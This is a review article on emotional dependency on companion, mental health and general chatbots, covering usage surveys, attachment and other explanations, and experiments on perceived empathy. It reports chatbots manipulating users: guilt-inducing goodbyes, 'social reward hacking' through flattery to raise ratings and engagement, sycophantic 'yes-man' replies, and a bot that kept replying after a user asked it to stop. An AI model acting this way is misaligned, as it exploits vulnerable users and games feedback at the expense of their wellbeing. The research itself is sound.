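# Emotional dependency on mental health and companion chatbots

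## The chatbots, their users and what dependency means

People are emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it so heavily to manage their feelings that being without it distresses them, or that they lose other sources of support. A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, by text or voice. People have confided in such programs since the 1960s. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, about a tenth to a third of adults said they turn to one for emotional support or company, depending on the country and how the question was worded. Only some of these people are dependent, and few surveys measure how many.

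### Three kinds of chatbot

A companion chatbot is one that its maker designs for an ongoing personal relationship. On Replika, for example, the user names a character, chooses its looks, and talks to it over months or years as a friend or partner. The personas on Character.AI are also companion chatbots. A mental health chatbot, such as Wysa, is one that its maker offers for psychological support or self-help. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, is built for many tasks, and some people who use it to write cover letters also use it to talk about a divorce.

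Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, to warn against applying results from mental health chatbots to companion chatbots. The best evidence that talking to a program can relieve symptoms in the short term comes from studies of mental health chatbots, while the evidence that companion chatbots have a lasting effect on loneliness is still thin.

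Users don't separate general assistants from companion chatbots as neatly as reviewers do, and a general assistant can become a companion without any change to the product. One American who answered the survey behind Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) calls ChatGPT "Bestie" and considers it a friend. About a fifth of respondents had given their chatbot a name.

The caring tone of these programs comes from their training. Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. People console each other in a good deal of that writing, so when a user types that her dog has died, the model is likely to generate condolences, word by word. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which, as Li and colleagues point out, can amplify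 supportive language. The company may also add a persona and a memory of past conversations. The model can then name the user's grief, mention the dog by name and ask how her daughter is taking it, although nobody wrote that reply in advance. A scripted program, by contrast, only selects from prewritten phrases and templates and fills in the blanks.

### ELIZA

People confided even in scripted chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed the program ELIZA in the mid-1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he wanted a platform for research into human-machine conversation and did not intend to invent the chatbot.

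ELIZA (Weizenbaum, 1966) scanned the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it according to a template, and reassembled the pieces with a stock phrase. It could turn any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X". If it found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

Weizenbaum modelled ELIZA on a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects the patient's own words back, because a therapist is one of the few people who can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. In his example, a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats". The patient assumes he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum wrote that speakers make this assumption themselves, and that it helps them keep up a "sense of being heard and understood".

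Weizenbaum's secretary became the famous case. In his 1976 account, quoted in *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024), she had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Students and colleagues also told ELIZA about troubles in their lives. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot*, the feeling of intimacy persisted even after Weizenbaum had explained how the program worked. Something similar happened at Stanford with a program called Doctor. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes how a computer scientist named Yershov typed that he was tired of traveling, the program printed "Tell me about your family", and he wrote out his worries about his wife and children while others looked on.

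These are anecdotes. Nobody counted how many users confided in the program, and the sessions were too short to show whether anyone came to depend on it. But the secretary and Yershov both knew they were talking to a program, so it is hard to explain the feeling as a simple mistake. Weizenbaum called the reaction delusional thinking. His daughter Miriam later objected that he had missed the human need in it. Some present-day users also describe knowing one thing and feeling another. A respondent to the Elon University survey wrote that AI does not care about its user, though "it is good at making me feel like it does".

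### How many people use chatbots this way

The main figures for Britain come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 adults before a four-week trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people did so more. These figures may overstate use among the general population, because people who agree to a month of conversations with an AI may be keener on them than others of the same age and sex.

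Of these users, 68% had used a general assistant and 5% a product designed for companionship. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents the same survey, explains that these shares cover only people who reported some emotional or social use, and that they could pick several products. Five percent of a third is under 2% of all adults, or roughly 33 people in the sample. Far more of the emotional use in this survey took place outside companion apps, although public discussion of dependency tends to center on them.

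American figures are lower, but the question was narrower. In a February 2026 survey of US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* again shows a large difference by age, with 20% of those aged 18 to 29 using chatbots for support, compared with 2% of those 65 and over.

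Three months later, the Elon University researchers classified a much higher share, 27% of adult internet users in the United States, as "AI companion users". The difference is largely one of definition, because they counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Entertainment was by far the most common, and only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when feeling lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

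The same problem is worse for teenagers. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, surveyed over 1,000 of them in the spring of 2025 and found that more than 70% had used AI companions and half used them regularly, according to The Express Tribune's *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (2025). That autumn, McClain, Anderson and colleagues at Pew asked Americans aged 13 to 17 what they used chatbots for. Only 12% mentioned emotional support or advice, and 16% mentioned casual conversation. The results probably differ because a teenager who has played with a Character.AI persona for fun has used a companion product but may never have sought comfort from it. The gap is too large to be plausibly explained by a few months of change.

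The broadest recent survey of young people, which Gallup conducted online with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November 2026 that 68% of respondents had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In most countries, companion users were more likely to rate the quality of the relationship as medium than as high or low, though almost half of Australians with AI friends rated it high, compared with only 12% of Poles. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one had used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users.

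These numbers measure use, and reliance is rarer, as far as anyone has measured it. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) describes a British survey of 750 people in which nearly 1 in 20 relied on AI for emotional support and 1 in 50 had chosen time with an AI companion over time with a real person. Here 1 in 50 is about fifteen people, so the second figure in particular could easily be off by half.

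### Six things that people confuse

Frequent use refers only to how often someone uses a chatbot. An accountant who asks ChatGPT forty spreadsheet questions a day is a very frequent user but may feel nothing about it. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily. Only a tenth ever use them for emotional support, so more than half of daily users do not. However, in the British sample, Kirk and colleagues found that heavy users of AI were about eleven times as likely as others to have sought company or support from it.

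Companionship is one reason people use a chatbot. A widower who chats with Replika about football while he cooks supper is using it for company. He may do this every evening and enjoy it, but hardly notice if he forgets to on vacation.

People can also form one-sided bonds with media figures, which psychologists call parasocial relationships. A woman who has listened to the same radio host every morning for years feels that she knows him and is hurt when he retires without saying goodbye, although he has never heard of her. Kirk and colleagues also use the term for relationships with AI, though it fits imperfectly because a chatbot, unlike the host, answers every message and may bring up what she wrote last week.

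In psychology, attachment has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech: a bond in which a person seeks closeness to someone, turns to them for comfort, explores from the security they give, and feels distress at separation. A toddler at a playground, for example, keeps his mother in sight, runs to her when he falls, ventures as far as the slide because she is there, and cries if she leaves. Adults form such bonds with partners and close friends and are usually better off for them, so attachment is not in itself a sign of trouble. Whether a bond with a chatbot can fully meet this definition is disputed.

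Emotional dependency means needing the chatbot, beyond using it for support. A student who opens a chatbot after every quarrel with her boyfriend is using it for support if she can also ring her sister or wait until the next day. She has become dependent on it if she either lies awake whenever the app is down or has stopped ringing her sister. Some users do become distressed during outages. AISI researchers followed a Reddit forum for Character.AI users and saw posts rise during one outage to more than thirty times the usual hourly number. Many of the people posting during outages described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, and some asked other users for support. People who post on a fan forum during an outage are the ones who mind most, so these posts are evidence that such distress exists, but not of how common it is.

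Addiction is a disorder in which a person loses control over a substance or an activity and continues despite serious harm. A familiar example is the gambler who bets the rent money, swears off gambling and soon goes back to it. A chatbot user would come near it if he had lost his job through talking all night, and had deleted and reinstalled the app several times. Kirk and colleagues distinguish severe dependency, which damages health or livelihood and which they call rare, from a milder and more common pattern in which too much of an activity displaces sleep, exercise or seeing people. People often use "addicted" for both. Kirk and colleagues note that half of Americans describe themselves as addicted to their phones, though probably not all of them have the disorder. The student who lies awake when the app is down is dependent in the sense used here, even if she is not addicted.

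Many users never come to need a chatbot. When Elon University researchers asked their broad group of users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 36% said they would not miss it at all, 40% would miss it a bit, and 24% would miss it a lot. Even missing it a lot is well short of being unable to do without it. Most of these people used the same few general assistants, yet they felt very differently about losing them. Why do some people who begin by using a chatbot often, or for a little company, form a bond with it and come to need it?

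## Four explanations of why users become dependent

A hypothetical nurse who works nights asks ChatGPT to help her word a complaint to her landlord. A few weeks later she asks it about a quarrel with her sister. By spring she talks to it every morning before she sleeps, and when the service goes down one morning, she lies awake. Researchers have four main explanations for cases like hers: how people bond, how companies tune their products, what users wrongly believe about the chatbot, and what users' lives lacked before they started using it.

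### Attachment

Attachment theory began with John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist who wanted to explain the tie between small children and their parents. He believed humans have an inborn system that makes them seek a protector when frightened or upset, and lets them relax once the protector responds. Later researchers extended the theory to friends and lovers, and then to pets, celebrities and objects. In *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, Xie and Pentina (2022) applied it to Replika after interviewing 14 users.

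On this view, dependency grows gradually. The nurse gets upset when nobody she knows is awake, so she opens the app and gets a kind reply. Over repeated exchanges, she forms what attachment researchers call an internal working model, a set of expectations about how the other will respond and how well she can cope alone. As long as the replies comfort her, she turns to the chatbot sooner and keeps it closer. Some of the Replika users left the app open beside them while they worked. Most people have several attachment figures, in a rough order of importance, and some researchers think that when one moves up, another moves down. If the chatbot reaches the top, the nurse calls her sister less, and a morning without the app leaves her feeling that she has nobody to turn to.

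De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companion chatbots do what an attachment figure does, and more consistently than people can. He compares them with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features: whether the other responds to you, seems to empathize, is available on demand, seems to have an inner life, validates your feelings, refrains from judging you, and makes you want to look after it. A dog is always there and never judges, but it can't tell its owner that she was right to be angry with her sister. A friend can, but he may be asleep or may side with the sister. Only companion chatbots appear to have all seven features, so De Freitas calls them "hyper attachment" objects and expects users to form unusually strong bonds with them. He compares typical cases, and his conclusion is a theoretical prediction rather than a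 measurement.

The wish to look after someone belongs to a different psychological system from the wish for comfort. Xie and Pentina report that many of the Replika users felt some responsibility for the chatbot's emotional wellbeing. They comforted it when it apologized for a mistake and cheered it up when it seemed sad, although they knew it was a program. According to De Freitas, companion apps take advantage of this when the user tries to leave, for example by answering a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who logs off at that point gives up a source of comfort and also leaves someone who seems to need her. De Freitas suspects that chatbots come to replace people partly because users give them the care they would otherwise give to others. He thinks older people who have lost family or a pet may be especially vulnerable, since they have fewer others to care for.

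He derives two predictions from the idea. First, if researchers strengthen a user's attachment, for instance by having her and the chatbot exchange confidences, a guilt-inducing goodbye from the chatbot should keep her in the conversation longer. Second, users who feel responsible for the chatbot should withdraw from other people more than users who seek just as much comfort from it but don't feel responsible for it.

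Attachment alone doesn't fully explain why the nurse becomes dependent, though. A dependable attachment figure normally makes people more independent, as when a toddler who trusts his mother ventures further from her. By the same logic, a chatbot that always answers kindly should make the nurse more willing to ring her sister. De Freitas largely accepts this and thinks that attachment to a chatbot can be good for people. He sees a danger when the chatbot becomes unreliable, because people tend to cling to a figure who responds inconsistently. An update that changes its character overnight or a clumsy reply in a crisis could have this effect. He also sees a danger when the chatbot pretends to be distressed, which makes leaving feel cruel. Both dangers depend on what the company does.

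### Product incentives

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) start from a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Developers usually assume that a person has fixed goals, which the system learns, and that her feedback shows how well it is doing. In a long relationship with a chatbot, however, the conversations can change both the goals and the feedback. In January the nurse might have welcomed a blunt reply suggesting that she had been unfair to her sister. By April, after months of gentle replies, she finds the same reply cold and gives it a thumbs-down. The chatbot now suits her preferences better, partly because its gentle replies have changed them.

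Kirk and colleagues therefore call for "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and emotional life affect each other. This raises questions that a user's ratings can't settle. Should a chatbot give her what she wants now, or what will do her good in a year? How can she keep making her own choices if the relationship keeps reshaping her preferences? How valuable is its company if it weakens her ties to people?

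When a system gets this wrong, the result may be what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. In AI safety research, reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success in a way the designers did not intend. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. A chatbot might be judged by its ratings, the length of its conversations or how much the user discloses, and it can raise all three through warmth and flattery at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

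The company then contributes to dependency by training its models on what users approve of in the moment, or by keeping the versions that hold their attention. Agreement, praise and invitations to continue do well by these measures, so later models produce more of them. The nurse finds the chatbot easier to talk to than anyone she knows, so she talks to it more, and her ratings, along with those of many other users, help shape the next model. This can happen without anyone planning it. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when it is unintended, because people can at least guard against a manipulator they recognize. But they do not assume that companies are innocent, and they quote Replika's chief executive on a companion that is always there and never criticizes: "how can you not fall in love with that?"

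Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, describe a similar course among 18 adults living in the United States who already used general assistants for emotional support. Most had started using them for work or study and gradually began discussing personal matters without deciding to, which the researchers call relational drift. Several called the chatbot a "yes-man". One participant could not remember how the personal conversations had started, and noticed the change only when one of them was upsetting. When the same person told the chatbot to stop and ask no more questions, it still replied, saying that it would not bother the user any further. Conversations between people usually come to a natural end, and therapists space out their sessions so that patients can practice coping in between. With the chatbots, users had to end the conversations themselves, sometimes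 while distressed. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that dependency is a foreseeable result of such design, and that companies which call it misuse are protecting themselves legally.

This can't be the whole explanation, because people confided in ELIZA, which had no ratings, subscriptions or investors. But the argument requires only that people already enjoy being liked and understood and that training favors whatever produces those feelings, not that companies created the tendency to bond with a machine. Its more distinctive claim is that the same person would become less dependent on a chatbot whose maker had tuned it to some other goal.

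### Mistaken belief

Another possible explanation is that users misunderstand what they are talking to. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that once someone explains a program in plain enough language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks that he could have written it himself.

People can easily mistake a chatbot's fluent language for a sign that it understands and cares, because the same inference is sound almost everywhere else. If a colleague tells a nurse how worn out she must be, and describes it well, he has probably been listening and he probably cares. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that until recently machines could rarely keep up a varied conversation, so people had little occasion to separate fluent language from thought. They call the resulting tendency "linguistic pareidolia", after the pareidolia that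 makes people see faces in clouds. The tendency may have an evolutionary origin. Some cognitive scientists believe that humans evolved to detect minds too readily, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is much less dangerous than failing to notice a real one.

Because the nurse mistakenly believes that the chatbot understands her, she tells it more. She takes its reassurance as the opinion of someone who knows her well, and stops asking the people who do. Eventually she is relying on the chatbot for judgment and concern that it doesn't have. If it is a mental health chatbot, she might also overestimate its skill. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, call this a therapeutic misconception and argue that companies' marketing encourages it. They worry that people will then use the chatbot as their only therapy, and want users to learn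 its limits.

If this explanation is right, accurate information should be enough to end a user's dependence. Some lawmakers seem to agree. The Milwaukee public radio station WUWM (2026) reported that New York and California are asking companies to remind users that the chatbot is not real.

A few of the Replika users behaved as Weizenbaum would have expected. One man had raised two Replikas to levels 43 and 37 in the app but felt no bond with either because they were "merely programs". Others talked to theirs less once they had worked out which keywords triggered scripted answers. But nearly all the users knew that Replika was software, and most felt some connection to it anyway. A man in the study by Vecchione and colleagues had a romantic relationship with a persona he had built. He said his heart rate still went up even though he knew he was talking to a robot that didn't care. Freire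 and colleagues also concede that knowing a chatbot is software may not stop people from responding to it as if it had a mind.

Someone who holds the mistaken-belief view can answer that these people knew a fact without grasping it. Weizenbaum had in mind a full explanation of how a program works, which a label saying "AI" does not provide. That is fair, although by one account the feeling of intimacy survived even his own explanations of ELIZA. Requiring a full explanation also makes the remedy harder to apply. Anyone can follow ELIZA's rules in an afternoon, but a large language model consists of billions of numbers that its own developers only partly understand, and few users will look at it and conclude that they could have written it. Even if complete understanding would free the user, it may be of little practical help to the nurse.

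### Unmet need

Perhaps the nurse was in difficulty before she opened the app. Kardefelt-Winther (2014), in *Problematizing excessive online gaming and its psychological predictors*, made a similar argument about heavy internet use. He thought psychologists should ask what people were getting out of it. They had modelled it on pathological gambling and were looking for the traits that made people lose control.

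In his account, a person has a problem she cannot easily solve, such as stress or isolation. She goes online for relief, or for something her life lacks, and finds it. The problem is still there the next day, so she goes back. In time she may lose sleep or neglect her friends, but she carries on because the experience is good for her on balance. In his doctoral thesis, *Excessive internet use* (2014), he wrote that "worse problems are alleviated". He calls this way of coping compensatory internet use. It may be unhealthy in the long run, but it can involve a conscious choice, whereas compulsion means a loss of control. *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use* extends the theory to chatbots, and treats some of what looks like addiction as an ordinary change in how people communicate and entertain themselves.

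Users often describe substantial relief, and their alternatives are often poor. Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had given up therapy because they could not afford it. One, who works remotely and sees few people, used Claude as a "pseudo friend". Another said she had nobody to talk things through with and wished she did. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a 40-year-old woman with a visible disability, who had struggled for years to leave her home, credited Replika with helping her overcome her withdrawal. About a third of the users in that study also reported some kind of harm, including shame about the relationship. The theory predicts this mixture, since Kardefelt-Winther argues that the same behavior can help and harm the same person.

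A user can have such a need without living alone. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* defines loneliness as a perceived gap between the connection people want and the connection they have, so a married woman with many friends can be lonely. Many of the users described in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) had people around them but wanted more depth, or closer attention to their feelings, than those people reliably gave.

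If the need comes first, heavy use is mostly a symptom of it, and heavy users would be worse off than other people even if the chatbot did them no harm. Taking the chatbot away would leave the nurse as tired and cut off as before, with one fewer way to cope. Changing her shifts might help more. One of the Replika users seems to fit this explanation. Xie and Pentina describe a man who felt close to his chatbot during the pandemic, but became indifferent and rude to it once the distancing rules relaxed and he could see people again.

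The argument's weakness is that "need" can be defined too broadly. If it includes wanting more attentive conversation than one's friends provide, almost everyone has the need, and it no longer explains why only some people become dependent. Using a chatbot can also increase a person's needs. After six months of talking to one that never tires, the nurse may need more patience from a listener than she did before, in which case the chatbot has helped create the need it meets.

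### Where the explanations fit together

All four explanations could be true of the nurse, each covering a different part of her history. Her unmet need explains why she tried the chatbot, since she had nobody to talk to at seven in the morning. The company's incentives explain why the chatbot was so good at comforting her. Its maker had tuned it to please her, which made it comforting enough for a bond to form. Attachment explains why she kept using it, and the bond may have felt safer because she half believed that the chatbot cared.

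Several writers combine these explanations. De Freitas argues that people are more likely to form unusual attachments when those close to them fail to provide security, and that companion app companies have a motive to exploit the bond because they make money from engagement. Vecchione and colleagues trace dependency to both gaps in care and engagement-driven design. *Loneliness to consumption intention* distinguishes two ways of compensating for what is missing, escaping into the app for a while and bonding with the AI, and only the second is attachment. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, combines mistaken belief with product incentives when it accuses businesses of making chatbots seem human because they know people will respond.

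The disagreements are narrower, but they affect what should be done. One is about whether mistaken belief helps cause dependency at all. Kirk and colleagues argue that an AI system can engage people socially without seeming human, as long as users perceive themselves to be in a relationship. A defender of the mistaken-belief view might reply that perceiving a relationship where only one party is present is itself the mistake. The two sides would still expect different results from reminding users that a chatbot isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, told The Independent that some people may confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human, and so won't tease them or turn the whole school against them. If so, a reminder wouldn't remove these users' reason for confiding in it. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots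 may be ineffective or even harmful*, they warn that reminders might even add to the distress of people who are already isolated.

The other disagreement is about who can become dependent. If incentives are the main cause, a contented person with good friends should also come to rely on a chatbot after enough weeks with one designed to win her affection. If unmet need is the main cause, she should lose interest. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, which draws on compensation theories, predicts that support from other people will weaken the link between social anxiety and dependence.

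The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own. Some predictions come directly from the explanation's proponents, and others are inferences from the steps they describe. Here, a label tells the user that a particular reply came from an AI, while reminders repeat this during an existing relationship.

| | Attachment | Product incentives | Mistaken belief | Unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
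| **Labelling a reply as AI** | Little effect, unless the label makes the reply seem less caring | Little effect, because the wording still pleases | The user feels much less understood | Little effect on people with no one else to ask; some may prefer an AI |
| **Weeks of repeated use** | The bond deepens with each comforting exchange; steady support may also build confidence elsewhere | Reliance grows, most of all with models tuned to please | Reliance fades as users notice the machine's limits, and lasts where they don't | Use rises and falls with the user's troubles |
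| **A sudden change to the chatbot** | Grief, and longing for the old character even if the new one is as capable | Users object if it becomes less agreeable, and are content if it becomes more so | The change exposes the machinery, and some users detach | Distress depends on the alternatives; users accept any substitute that brings the same relief |
| **Lonely against well-connected users** | Stronger bonds where close others are unreliable, though anyone can form one | Both become more reliant, the lonely perhaps sooner | Knowledge of how chatbots work matters more than loneliness | Lonely users rely on it far more; others do so only if they lack something else |
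| **Reminders that it is a machine** | The bond survives, and the reminder may hurt | Little effect while the company rewards the same behavior | Dependency falls | Little effect, or added distress for isolated users |

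## How empathic replies make a user feel understood

Each of these explanations depends on the nurse feeling understood. If the replies had seemed canned, she would not have formed a bond, given good ratings, had the illusion of being cared for or found relief. To feel understood, she has to sense both that the chatbot grasps what she thinks and feels and that it cares. Experiments suggest that learning the speaker is a machine weakens the second impression more than the first.

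### From disclosure to closeness

Psychologists studied how people make each other feel understood long before chatbots could do it. Harry Reis and his colleagues describe a sequence in which one person reveals something personal, the other responds, and the first judges whether the response shows understanding, validation and care. They call that judgment perceived partner responsiveness. It depends on how the response comes across, so a husband who understands his wife but barely replies won't make her feel understood. When she does feel understood, she feels closer to him and tells him more next time.

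Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva tested whether the same sequence works with a chatbot, in two experiments that Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*. In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes with a language model about anything they liked. The researchers had instructed the model to be either warm and empathetic or factual and unemotional, or had left it on its default setting. People who talked to the warm version felt closer to it. People felt about as close to the default version as to the factual one, so most of the added closeness came from the instruction to be warm and empathetic.

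In the second experiment, the chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk questions or deeply personal ones. The personal questions made people feel closer to it only indirectly. They led people to disclose more, people who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. The chatbot's tone mattered more than the topic. These were single short chats, mostly with young adults, but the steps match those Reis described between people.

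People who talked to the warm version in the first experiment also saw it as more capable of emotion. On the mistaken-belief view, users first suppose that the chatbot has a mind and then feel understood by it. But the warmer wording increased both the belief and the feeling, so the feeling may come first and lead to the belief. The experiment doesn't show which came first, because the researchers measured both after the chat.

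### One exchange, cue by cue

Suppose the nurse types that she has worked five nights in a row and has just snapped at her sister, who complained on the phone that the nurse never comes to anything. The chatbot replies: "Five nights in a row, and then a call about what you've missed. That sounds lonely as well as tiring. Anyone would snap. Was this about your mother's birthday, the one you were dreading last week?"

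The first sentence of the reply repeats facts from her message, which ELIZA could also do. But this reply also puts the facts in an order that explains the quarrel, so she may infer that the chatbot understood what happened.

The second sentence names a feeling she had not mentioned. If she was in fact lonely, it is probably the strongest cue in the reply, because the chatbot seems to have noticed something she held back. The model generated the word because people who describe weeks like hers often mention loneliness. A wrong guess can have the opposite effect. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* (Haque and Rubya, 2023) analyzed 6,245 app-store reviews of ten mental health chatbots. Users liked personal, humanlike conversation, but lost interest when a chatbot answered inappropriately or made wrong assumptions about them.

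The reply "Anyone would snap" validates the nurse's reaction. She may infer that the chatbot has considered both sides of the quarrel and agreed with her, although it has only her account.

The last sentence recalls an earlier conversation. The app saved a note or an old transcript and added it to the text from which the model generated this reply. When a friend asks about something the user dreaded last week, he has usually thought about her since. She may feel remembered by the chatbot too, even though it has not thought about her between conversations.

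The user answers the chatbot's question by saying that she volunteered for the shift on her mother's birthday to get out of going, which she has told nobody else. The chatbot can use this in its next reply, and it now has information about the quarrel that her sister doesn't.

### What an AI label changes

The nurse knows that she is typing to a program. To find out how much that matters, researchers have to separate the effect of a reply's words from the effect of who the reader believes wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) did this in *AI can help people feel heard*. They asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives. Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, replied to some of them, and other participants replied to the rest, with instructions to make the person feel understood. The replies were similar in length. The researchers then told each reader that the reply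 came from a person or from Bing Chat, which was true for some and false for others.

In all, 456 people rated how heard their replies made them feel on a seven-point scale. In a reanalysis of the public data by cjleelab's Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, AI replies averaged 5.74 and human replies 5.17. Replies that readers believed came from a person averaged 5.81, and those they believed came from an AI averaged 5.13. Cheryl Wakslak told her business school, USC Marshall, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out".

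The two effects cancel out less evenly on the other ratings. The last column of the table adds the two effects, which gives a rough comparison between an AI reply labeled as AI and a human reply labeled as human.

| Rating (seven-point scale) | Effect of AI wording | Effect of an AI label | Honest AI against honest human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| Reply captured what I said | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
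| Responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

The AI label lowered readers' sense of connection about three times as much as it lowered the reply's perceived accuracy. Readers who thought a machine had written to them still mostly agreed that the reply had got their situation right, but they felt less close to the machine.

The experiment compared the AI's replies with those of untrained strangers, not good friends or therapists. The AI's replies also weren't very original. Of the ten that appear in the reanalysis, eight contain some version of "that sounds like a very difficult situation", and seven mention what the reader deserves. Anyone who read all ten would notice the template, but each participant read only one, which included details from their own life, such as a son or a broken-down truck.

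In the nine studies of *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025), with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote every reply and only the label, human or AI, varied. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. That fits the pattern in the table, since a reader can check whether a reply describes her problem correctly, but an expression of sympathy means little unless somebody feels it. Participants who suspected, without prompting, that a supposedly human writer had used AI also rated the reply lower.

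Believing that a reply came from an AI reduces its perceived empathy less in some settings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated the same advice as less empathic when they thought it came from an AI rather than a human, but the effect was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Advice attributed to a human working with an AI was rated no more empathic than advice attributed to an AI alone.

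All of these people read replies without having a conversation. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a conversation in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They gave 492 students in Germany a version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering questions for about 15 minutes. Some students answered small-talk questions and others personal ones. After each answer, they read their supposed partner's answer. Either a real student or a language model playing an invented student had written the partner's answers in advance. The students then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last.

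Students who got the personal questions and believed their partner was human felt closer when the answers came from the AI (an average of 4.48) than when they came from real students (3.85). There was no clear difference after small talk. The AI's characters revealed more about themselves than the real students did, and students felt closer to partners who revealed more. Sharing personal details is therefore probably an empathic cue too, even when the model has invented them.

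Telling students that their partner was an AI made them feel less close to it. Averaged over both kinds of partner, closeness after the personal questions was 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 without it. Closeness still grew during the conversation, by about 1.0 point with the label and 1.2 points without it, so more than half of the final gap existed before the first personal question. However, Kleinert and colleagues excluded students with mental health difficulties, who are among the people most likely to turn to a chatbot for comfort.

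### When it helps that nobody is there

Knowing that the listener is a machine can also make disclosure easier. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of support after minor slights, such as a rude remark, with 3,341 employed American adults. Four of the studies used real conversations rather than imagined ones. The researchers traced two benefits to people's expectation that an AI has little capacity for feeling. People worried less that an AI would think badly of them, and they felt better afterwards. They also expected so little empathy that the AI's replies easily exceeded their expectations, which made the support seem more effective.

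The first benefit would help explain why the nurse told the chatbot about the shift she had volunteered for, since a colleague might have thought less of her. Earlier research cited in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025) reports that some Replika users trusted the app more because they were so aware that it was an AI. The second benefit may be temporary. Raveendhran and Foulk point out that expectations may change as people get used to AI support, and users who come to expect warm replies would no longer be pleasantly surprised by them.

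Given the choice, most people in these experiments still wanted a human. Participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues consistently chose human interaction when they wanted emotional engagement, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* adds that some would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately. A later paper, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found the same preference. Many people confide in chatbots despite this preference, but the experimenters supplied a willing human, and outside the experiments there may not be one. At seven in the morning, the nurse's only alternative to the chatbot may be a sister who is angry with her, or she may have nobody else at all.

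### Perceived empathy over weeks

Researchers have to follow users over time to learn whether the feeling of being understood grows with use. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal and social matters for at least ten minutes a day. Another 60 carried on using the internet and AI as usual. Over five weeks in the summer of 2024, ratings of the AI's empathy rose by 34.7% in the first group and 8.9% in the second.

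ChatGPT users gave their chatbot the lowest empathy ratings at the start and reported the largest increase, 57%. Low expectations may be part of the reason. Of 59 people who saw more empathy by the end and thought the AI had met or exceeded their expectations, 22 had expected little or no emotional intelligence from it.

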